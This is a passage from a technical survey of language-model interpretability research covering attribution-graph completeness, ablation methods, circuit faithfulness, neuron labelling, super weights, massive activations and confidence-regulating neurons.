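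The transcoder's output never matches the real MLP output exactly, so the graph also contains "error nodes", which supply the difference, or residual. With these nodes, the graph reproduces the model's output perfectly, so comparing outputs cannot show how much the features explain. The completeness score measures this.

To calculate it, we take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of connections, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

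A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. We then find how much of each node's input comes from error nodes, and average over the nodes, giving more weight to those with more influence on the answer:

completeness = Σ influence(t) × [1 − error share(t)] / Σ influence(t).

The answer node has a weight of 1. A second measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the answer that comes from the prompt's words rather than from error nodes.

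Suppose the answer gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, while the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) / 1.9 ≈ 0.71. The replacement score is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because it excludes paths that start at error nodes. For one real prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reported a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

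These scores also depend on how much of the graph a researcher keeps, because the parts they remove count as errors. A graph for an invented acronym scored 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Attribution graphs have an advantage for finding exceptions. If an unusual neuron is active on the prompt and the features fail to reproduce its effect, that effect ends up in an error node and lowers the score. Because the score uses absolute values, an effect counts even if it works against the answer. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the capitalization and spelling of a request for malware and gave it to a model. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, a clear sign that the explanation didn't cover this input. However, the score doesn't identify the neurons responsible, and someone has to think of trying the prompt.

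A graph can also score high while leaving out an important part of the computation. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before. This omission doesn't create an error node. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the answer depends on a feature having been switched off.

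Grouping features has the same problem as using templates. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) simplifies graphs by combining related features, and uses scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence on the output, that comes from grouped features. Every grouped feature gets full credit, even if it behaves differently from the rest of its group.

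A more complete description can also leave out distinctive detail. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on single words with ones trained on the average over a whole message. A language model judged the averaged features to be the more complete description in 87.9% of comparisons with the alternatives. But when asked to pick the right message from ten candidates, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with the averaged features and 95.0% with the best selection of single-word features.

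### The choice of ablation

All the scores that rely on ablation also depend on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers have to make: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole parts or single connections, what to put in place of the original values, which words to do this for, whether to destroy the signal or restore it in a damaged run, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

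Miller and colleagues varied the scoring method on published circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects, and found that apparently minor changes often led to significantly different scores. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every test input. If we set it to zero (zero ablation), the next layer loses a value it normally receives, and the answer may change. If we replace it with its average (mean ablation), nothing changes, because the average is also 5. So if the answer does change under zero ablation, the unit belongs in the circuit by that method but not by mean ablation. Both results are correct, because zero ablation measures whether the network needs the unit's output at all, while mean ablation measures whether it needs the way that output varies between test inputs.

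In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness can prefer the worse of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks on ordinary language models, including the indirect-object task, and ten small models with known mechanisms. Each circuit received two scores:

- Faithfulness, on 100 prompts: how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible answers matched the full model's.
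- Behaviour, on 100 other prompts: how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For a task about comparing years, any correct year counted.)

The researchers always computed the behaviour score with resampling ablation, which replaces signals from outside the circuit with signals from another prompt. For faithfulness, they also tried replacing those signals with averages or zeros. They called a pair of circuits "misranked" if the circuit with the better behaviour score had the lower faithfulness.

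Researchers made variants of known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. On four language-model tasks, ranking the variants by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order under resampling. On the task about years, using zeros instead of resampling raised the share from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the required behaviour 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

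They then compared circuits from four automatic search methods. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the search method. With the search methods combined, the rate was 18.0% for resampling, 27.6% for averages and 41.2% for zeros.

Many of these mistakes were small. Under resampling, the average loss in the misranked pairs was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points for each search method. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, one percentage point is about three answers out of 300. The two scores also measure slightly different things, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still choose a different answer when two options are nearly tied. The behaviour score also relies on ablation, so it doesn't directly measure what the circuit does in the intact network. The large losses under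 zero ablation are more worrying than the overall rates under resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute this to the way ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit may score well because it copes with these artificial inputs, even if the model doesn't normally use it. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. For 96 pairs, they found a selection that corrected the ranking and also did so on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically one group with 17 connections, was enough.

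Geng and colleagues' results matter to anyone looking for exceptional neurons, though their study had a different aim. An automatic search that maximises faithfulness can discard a part that is important in the intact network and keep another only because it still works under the ablation. If the discarded part was the exception, the final circuit will look more regular than the network is.

### Inputs that nobody tested

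Even with a perfect choice of ablation, these scores can't detect a neuron that outputs zero on every test input and on every input that supplies the replacement values. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all replace its output with zero, so ablating it changes nothing, and F is the same with or without it, whatever other parts we remove. Adding the neuron to the circuit therefore doesn't change faithfulness, the incompleteness score for any K, or the effect of removing the circuit. The minimality criterion requires us to leave the neuron out, because no choice of K gives it an effect.

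A completeness test might still activate an exceptional neuron, because ablating other parts can put the network into a state that no ordinary test input produces. But the neuron's effect would be mixed up with the ablation's other effects, and we would have no obvious reason to connect it with a rare input.

Testing more inputs helps only if some of them can activate the neuron. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, a list of 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. If the neuron responds only to something that these templates and lists can't produce, no number of sentences generated from them will activate it.

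I think it's a fair defence of the research that a circuit is only supposed to explain one task. GPT-2 small also continues recipes and football reports, but the circuit for indirect objects doesn't need to include a neuron for football. A circuit that included everything that could matter on any input would be the whole network, and we would learn nothing by finding it.

But it is hard to define the boundaries of a task. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk, so that both names occur twice. A person would still say that the answer is Mary and that the task is the same. GPT-2 preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

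Knowing from the circuit that the model relies on detecting duplicates gave Wang and colleagues the idea for the experiment, though they acknowledge that somebody could have found these examples without it. But the circuit's scores did not indicate that the model would make these errors. On the new sentences, the heads that steer attention away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which did not appear in the original test sentences. The researchers did not fully understand how this led to the errors.

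A description that is right for one task can also be wrong or incomplete for the same part in another task. When the researchers gave GPT-2 random words that repeated in the same order, most of the name movers, backups and negative heads also affected its predictions, although there was no indirect object to find. "Name mover" describes what a head does in sentences with an indirect object, and the completeness test doesn't measure whether that description fits the head in general.

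The reply therefore works for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model contains a neuron that does something harmful on rare inputs. Collecting circuits for more tasks isn't enough, because each circuit covers only inputs that somebody thought to test. A neuron that acts only on other inputs could be missing from every circuit, even if each had a perfect completeness score.

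## What does a short description leave out of a language-model neuron?

A circuit lists the neurons that matter for a task, but researchers still have to work out what each one does. In a language model, they usually describe a neuron with a short phrase such as "mentions of Colorado". This label is a kind of template because it covers every time the neuron fires, and a researcher who trusts it won't check each case.

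A label summarizes a neuron's behavior without relying on symmetry. We can predict a curve detector's weights by rotating another's, but no operation turns one mention of Colorado into another. The label lets us predict only roughly when the neuron will fire.

Exceptions to a label are also different, in that each is a set of occasions on which a single neuron does something the label doesn't mention. Tigges and colleagues reported an example, the rare "Tornado mode" of the Colorado neuron. They use "mode" to mean a group of firings that play the same role in the model's computation.

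### Neurons that several models share

For a long time, few researchers expected such labels to work. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

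Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for a readable minority by asking which neurons reappear when somebody trains the same model again. They took five versions of GPT-2 that differed in their random starting weights and ran them on 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). For each neuron in the first version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it most strongly. A search through thousands of neurons will always turn up a fairly good match, so they repeated it with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

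excess correlation = average over the other versions of (best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures).

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) scored above 0.5, a threshold for which the researchers claim no principled basis. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in a small Pythia model.

These "universal" neurons fell into a few families. Some fire on a particular letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. One description with a blank for the letter covers all of these neurons, much as one template and a list of angles cover the curve detectors. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, the position in the text, or medical writing. One neuron lowers the probability of any whole number between 1700 and 2050, which makes the model less likely to predict a year.

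Over 95% of the neurons were outside these families. Their inputs typically followed a bell curve, while a universal neuron's input was usually negative and occasionally very high, as we would expect if the neuron detected one specific thing. A bell curve has no natural boundary between firing and not firing. A label based on the strongest examples for a neuron with bell-curve inputs describes one end of a continuous range and may not describe the middle well.

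A good match between models doesn't show that a label is complete, either. Suppose two neurons fire equally strongly on the same 1% of tokens, and one of them also fires on one further token in 100,000. Their correlation is still about 0.9995. A neuron without a counterpart in other models may still have a clear function. In late 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons have one.

### Nine poles in ten

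In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers to get its activation:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

Here x is the neuron's input, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor is close to zero when g·x is strongly negative, so it works like a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its activation times w, a fixed list of outgoing weights, to a running total that all later layers take as input. Because a negative activation adds a negative multiple of w, positive and negative activations can serve different functions, and researchers count them separately as two "poles".

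Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reported similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

This estimate counts every pole equally, regardless of how often it fires or what depends on it. In a model with a million neurons, the 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The estimate depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron activates strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people associated with him. A Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, including weak activations tends to add related subjects and seldom makes a readable neuron unreadable.

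Some apparent exceptions were artifacts of the tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the three belong together, but someone who had only the label "words containing iy" would predict no response to "do it yourself". The 90% therefore counts poles whose uses make sense together once a researcher has studied them. The share whose every firing a one-line label would predict could be much lower.

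There is also a theoretical reason to expect few arbitrary mixtures. Many researchers had attributed them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models do something like this in the running total but not in the neurons, partly because doing it everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, neurons should rarely have unrelated jobs, but they could still have offshoots like "do it yourself".

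### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this "mixture of experts" model, many neurons belong to separate groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. One further expert is always on. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

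The 320 neurons were chosen separately for each token. A neuron that is nearly always silent would still be included when a rare phrase made it fire strongly, so the experiment removes weak activations but keeps strong, rare ones. This is good evidence that a description of strong firings covers most of what the model relies on in ordinary text, but it provides no evidence about whether any particular neuron's description is complete.

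The 2.9% is also an average over tokens, so different changes in the loss on individual tokens can produce it. If the original loss was 2.00, for example, it rose by 0.058. Every token might have become slightly harder to predict, or 99 tokens in 100 might be unaffected while the loss on the last one rose by 5.8, which would divide the probability of the correct token by about 330.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) made a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders. When researchers ran a model on an autoencoder's reconstruction of a single layer, the rise in loss could look small, but Bushnaq estimated that the model usually performed like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In a thought experiment, Bushnaq suggested that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might leave its output fairly similar, because the remaining 5% could handle the most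 common predictions. If so, the same percentage rise in loss could mean more damage in a larger model.

### How good are the descriptions?

To find a neuron's modes, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and how later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a much larger causal effect than the others, though they accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

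The Colorado neuron's outgoing weights are fixed, so at a given strength and sign it makes the same contribution to the running total in both of its modes. Any difference in the result must come from the rest of the text, which affects how later layers use that contribution. An accurate account of a rare mode therefore has to include some of this context, and a one-line label has little room for it.

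AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers scored in several ways. In one test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text.

Random text makes the judge's task fairly easy. Hardly any random passage has anything to do with Colorado, so the judge could do well with the label "Colorado" even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

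The accuracy also depends on the mix of passages. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate a neuron and 5% of those that don't, and the neuron fires in one ordinary passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. The real error rates may differ between the two groups, but we can't tell from the 95% figure alone.

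Omitting a rare mode from a description would barely affect the description's accuracy on a test. If one in 1,000 of a neuron's firings belonged to that mode, a random sample of 100 passages that make the neuron fire would have less than a 10% chance of including an example of it. Even if the sample included one, and the test also had 100 other passages, the mistake would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

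Another test is closer to subtracting a template. A model read the description and simulated the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these simulated activations repaired:

share recovered = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired.

The simulation scored 73%. Suppose that ablating a neuron adds 0.010 to the loss and that the most any simulation could repair in this test is 0.008. The simulation then repaired about 0.0058, or 58% of the whole effect. The missing part could come from a rare mode, but it could equally come from small errors in the simulated strength of ordinary firings.

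This score covers only high activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe. The 94% in between matter much less on average, but their descriptions are also the least precise. If a behaviour depended on small contributions from many neurons, we could have a good description of every neuron and still miss the behaviour.

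The agents could also use a description to write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that they had found something the neuron responds to. But one such text is enough to pass the test, and nothing steers a search for the strongest response toward a second mode with weaker responses.

### Labelling a neuron by what it adds

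Whether an occasion counts as an exception can depend on whether we label the neuron by what activates it or by what it adds to the running total. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the running total in both cases. The tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

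They read these contributions with the J-lens, which translates a list of numbers inside the model into the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens is made by averaging derivatives over many positions in text. These derivatives measure how small changes inside a model affect what it computes later. Some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey built a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. Even a label for a neuron's output is therefore based on an average over contexts.

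Shone and Dunlap got their figure of about 1% or fewer for unrelated concepts by reading these contributions. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. If that holds, a researcher doesn't need to relabel the same contribution for every layer.

Facts are harder to link to individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. In their later work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tried using neurons to detect harmful text and to help auditors.

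### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a small number of neurons can be enough for a narrow task. This matters because readable neurons would be of limited use if every behaviour needed a huge number of them. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Each sentence had a partner with the subject switched between singular and plural. They used 300 pairs to find a circuit for each of four sentence types and 40 other pairs to test it.

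To choose the neurons, they estimated each one's effect on the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. The estimate multiplies the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that activation:

score = average over pairs of (change in activation × sensitivity).

Arora and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest scores and replaced the others with their average activations. They scored each circuit by the share of the logit difference it recovered (ideally 1) and the share that remained when the circuit was removed (ideally 0). The baseline for both was a model with every neuron ablated. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons came close to both ideals, though the count of 200 treats the same neuron at different positions in the sentence as separate neurons.

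Earlier researchers needed far more units, partly because they looked at an MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating sensitivity then closed the remaining gap between neuron circuits and sparse autoencoder circuits. Unlike circuits built from autoencoder features, circuits of neurons also have no reconstruction error, because neurons are the model's own parts.

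Selecting neurons by average score can still miss some that matter. A neuron that shifts the logit difference by 3 in one training pair and has no effect in the other 299 scores 0.01, the same as a neuron that shifts it by 0.01 every time. A neuron that responds equally to both sentences in every pair scores zero, even if it is essential to processing them. Arora and colleagues repeated the search without partner sentences, using zero activation as the comparison, and reached the same conclusions. This method no longer misses neurons because they respond equally to both sentences, but averaging can still hide a neuron that has a large effect on only a few sentences.

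### Larger models need more neurons

The 92.2% came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion weights, to see whether the figure holds for others. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were "dense", meaning they use all their neurons for every token instead of only those in selected experts.

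In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
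| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are much larger than Arora and colleagues' 200, but the tests were different. The verb-agreement circuit only had to preserve the choice between two verb forms, and the ablated neurons were set to their average values. inneratom-ai's models had to predict all kinds of text with the weaker neurons set to zero.

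Even if every neuron had a good label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one prediction. If Cammarata's 2–4% also applied to those neurons, which no one has checked, about 5,700 to 11,400 of them would have no label.

However, the increase doesn't show that the individual neurons are messy. Cammarata trained image networks of very different sizes and found that a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific kinds. On that account, a larger model should need more neurons even if each one became easier to describe. inneratom-ai's study measured how many neurons a model needs, not whether their descriptions are right. A test of the 90% estimate is due to follow.

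inneratom-ai also recalculated the original result. Tigges and colleagues had left the always-on expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%, which is still a small minority.

A second criticism is that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to their expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. In such a model, a label may describe a neuron's response only to the narrow range of text it usually receives. We don't know whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert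 depends much less on what the token is.

### The choice of texts

These figures all depend on the texts used to obtain them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues but asked what their texts contained. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, and an explanation that works on familiar text may not help with that. testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should at least let us predict more about what the model will do than we could from reading the prompt.

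The post proposes testing the descriptions on several harder kinds of text: patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random words, "glitch tokens" known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It reports no results on any of them, so it points out a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions would fail there. The worry has some precedent in a 2021 finding that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap list among the older objections to studying neurons.

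Using a large corpus addresses part of this criticism. Something that occurs once in 10 million tokens should appear about 1,000 times in 10 billion, so researchers who looked for rare modes of ordinary language would have plenty of examples. But the corpus won't contain phrases invented after it was compiled, and a description based on it could include the neuron's response to them only by luck.

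## How much can one unusual neuron or weight matter?

In some language models, setting a single weight to zero reduces the output to gibberish. Yet in the same kinds of model, removing a single neuron usually changes almost nothing. Whether a neuron looks extreme doesn't reliably show whether it is important. The best-known cases of a tiny part with a huge effect stand out from the model's other weights and activations, not from a family like the curve detectors, because they belong to no known family.

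### The super weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. That weight connects neuron 7003 in an early layer to one entry, or channel, of the running total. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on text from Wikipedia. Its average accuracy on seven tests of language and reasoning fell from 70.1% to 35.1%.

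They also removed the 7,000 other largest weights, including some larger than this one. Accuracy fell only to 69.2%, and perplexity rose to 6.08.

Neuron 7003 already has a high activation, and the super weight turns it into an enormous value in channel 3968. Skip connections then carry that value through the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the weight but restored the enormous value by hand, accuracy rose to 50.1%, recovering a little over 40% of the loss, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without the weight, the model overpredicts common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

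In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (July 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights of the same type and found no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this evidence is weak, because the super weight in Llama-7B wasn't the largest weight and their test could have missed others like it. One of the models where they found no effect, Llama-3.2-1B, depends heavily on a few extreme values.

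### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described such values. These "activations" are entries in the running total, not the outputs of single neurons. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 entries for a short sentence were massive activations. The largest exceeded 2,000, while the median entry was about 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

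Setting these four massive activations to zero in one layer made perplexity too large for the computer to represent, while zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. But replacing the massive activations with their averages left perplexity unchanged at 5.47. They therefore look essential under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. The two methods can conflict in this way for any part whose output hardly varies.

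The explanation is that later tokens attend heavily to the tokens with massive activations and receive nearly the same information from them each time, which in effect adds a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with such a constant built into its attention layers. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing test on many more models and found that the collapse was far from general:

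| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

All of these models have values that are "massive" by the same definition, which is over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse, and even two sizes of Gemma 3 gave very different results.

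Later work explains how one neuron can produce such large values. As in other recent models, a neuron in LLaMA-3.2-1B computes SiLU(g·x) × (u·x). If one channel of the input has a large value t and the gate is open, both factors grow in proportion to t, so

activation ≈ gᵢuᵢt²,

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's two weights for that channel. Doubling t makes the activation about four times as large. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that channel 894 has this role in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, its value was 8.8 for the first token and no more than about 1 for the others. They calculated how much each of the layer's 8,192 neurons would contribute as that value grew, and neuron 1417 accounted for 99.98% of the total when they squared the contributions.

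Researchers tested this by feeding the layer random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in channel 894, but not when it was in either of two other channels.

This partly corrects *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, March 2026), which also derived squared growth, but by assuming that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues found that assumption approximately true in only one of six models.

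Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. So although a trained model can collapse when its massive activations are removed, an equally good model can learn to work with much smaller ones.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

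Some neurons have a large effect that an accuracy test would barely detect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", last-layer neurons with unusually large outgoing weights. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy.

These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the final step, which converts the running total into logits, nearly ignores. They work through the normalisation just before that step. In simplified form,

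logits = W(x − mean) / s,

where x is the running total, s is the standard deviation of its entries, and W is the matrix that produces the logits. An entropy neuron makes s larger without adding much to any logit directly, so all the logits shrink together. Suppose there are only two possible words and their logits differ by 4. The first word has a probability of 98%. If s doubles, the difference falls to 2 and the probability to 88%, but the first word is still the favourite.

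To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages and measured the change in loss, once with s free to change and once with s held fixed. Fixing s made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons.

The strongest result came from repeated text, which GPT-2 small predicts very confidently the second time. When the researchers stopped neuron 2378's activation from rising above its average during the first occurrence, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally works as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

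*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation. In a version of GPT-2 Medium without the normalisation, ablating the three main confidence neurons no longer had an effect, and the model was overconfident. But according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), confidence neurons stay nearly the same when developers train a finished language model further, so they can't explain why its confidence changes. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that ablating them also changed whether models relied on the prompt or on stored knowledge, more often than ablating random neurons did.

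### Most neurons have little effect on their own

These cases are unusual. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) found that the vast majority of weights in language models have minimal impact. Neurons follow a similar pattern. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that disabled 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons, chosen for their connection with grammar. This changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed it in about 3.6%.

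Even neurons with a clear function can seem unimportant when removed one at a time. In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an", in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

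Shilov and colleagues then disabled nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers and tried every combination of the six neurons. With all six active, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even when the one removed was neuron 11888 in layer 14, which could produce most of the group's effect alone. Removing that neuron and one particular other raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. They call this "redundant voting".

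Some groups have no spare members. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in a text, removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy can also hide the parts whose joint removal does the most damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that zeroing as few as three "critical neurons" could make a model collapse. When they asked a model with 70 billion weights for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% after they zeroed the first neuron, 46% after the second and 0.0005% after the third. But they use "neuron" more broadly than usual. Their figures for Llama-3-8B imply about 226 million neurons, roughly 500 times the number in its hidden layers. Many of the critical neurons are in the matrices where Yu and colleagues found super weights, so the two studies may partly describe the same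 thing.

### Do other parts really compensate?

Researchers have often seen other parts of a network take over the work of an ablated part, as the backup heads did in GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that much of this is ordinary behaviour that the ablation makes visible, rather than an emergency response.

They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model turned out to be responsible for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. The researchers then changed these main neurons' activations gradually, from their normal value (λ = 1) to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They found that another part's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

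E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part's contribution when λ is 0, and γ measures how strongly the part responds to the main neurons. If γ is negative, the part is a "counterweight". With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −3, the part normally contributes −2, which lowers the right answer's score. If an ablation moves λ to 0, the part contributes +1. It follows the same rule in both cases, though it seems to have switched on to help. If the ablation directly lowers the right answer's score by 5 points, the counterweight's change from −2 to +1 offsets 3 of them, and we measure a loss of only 2.

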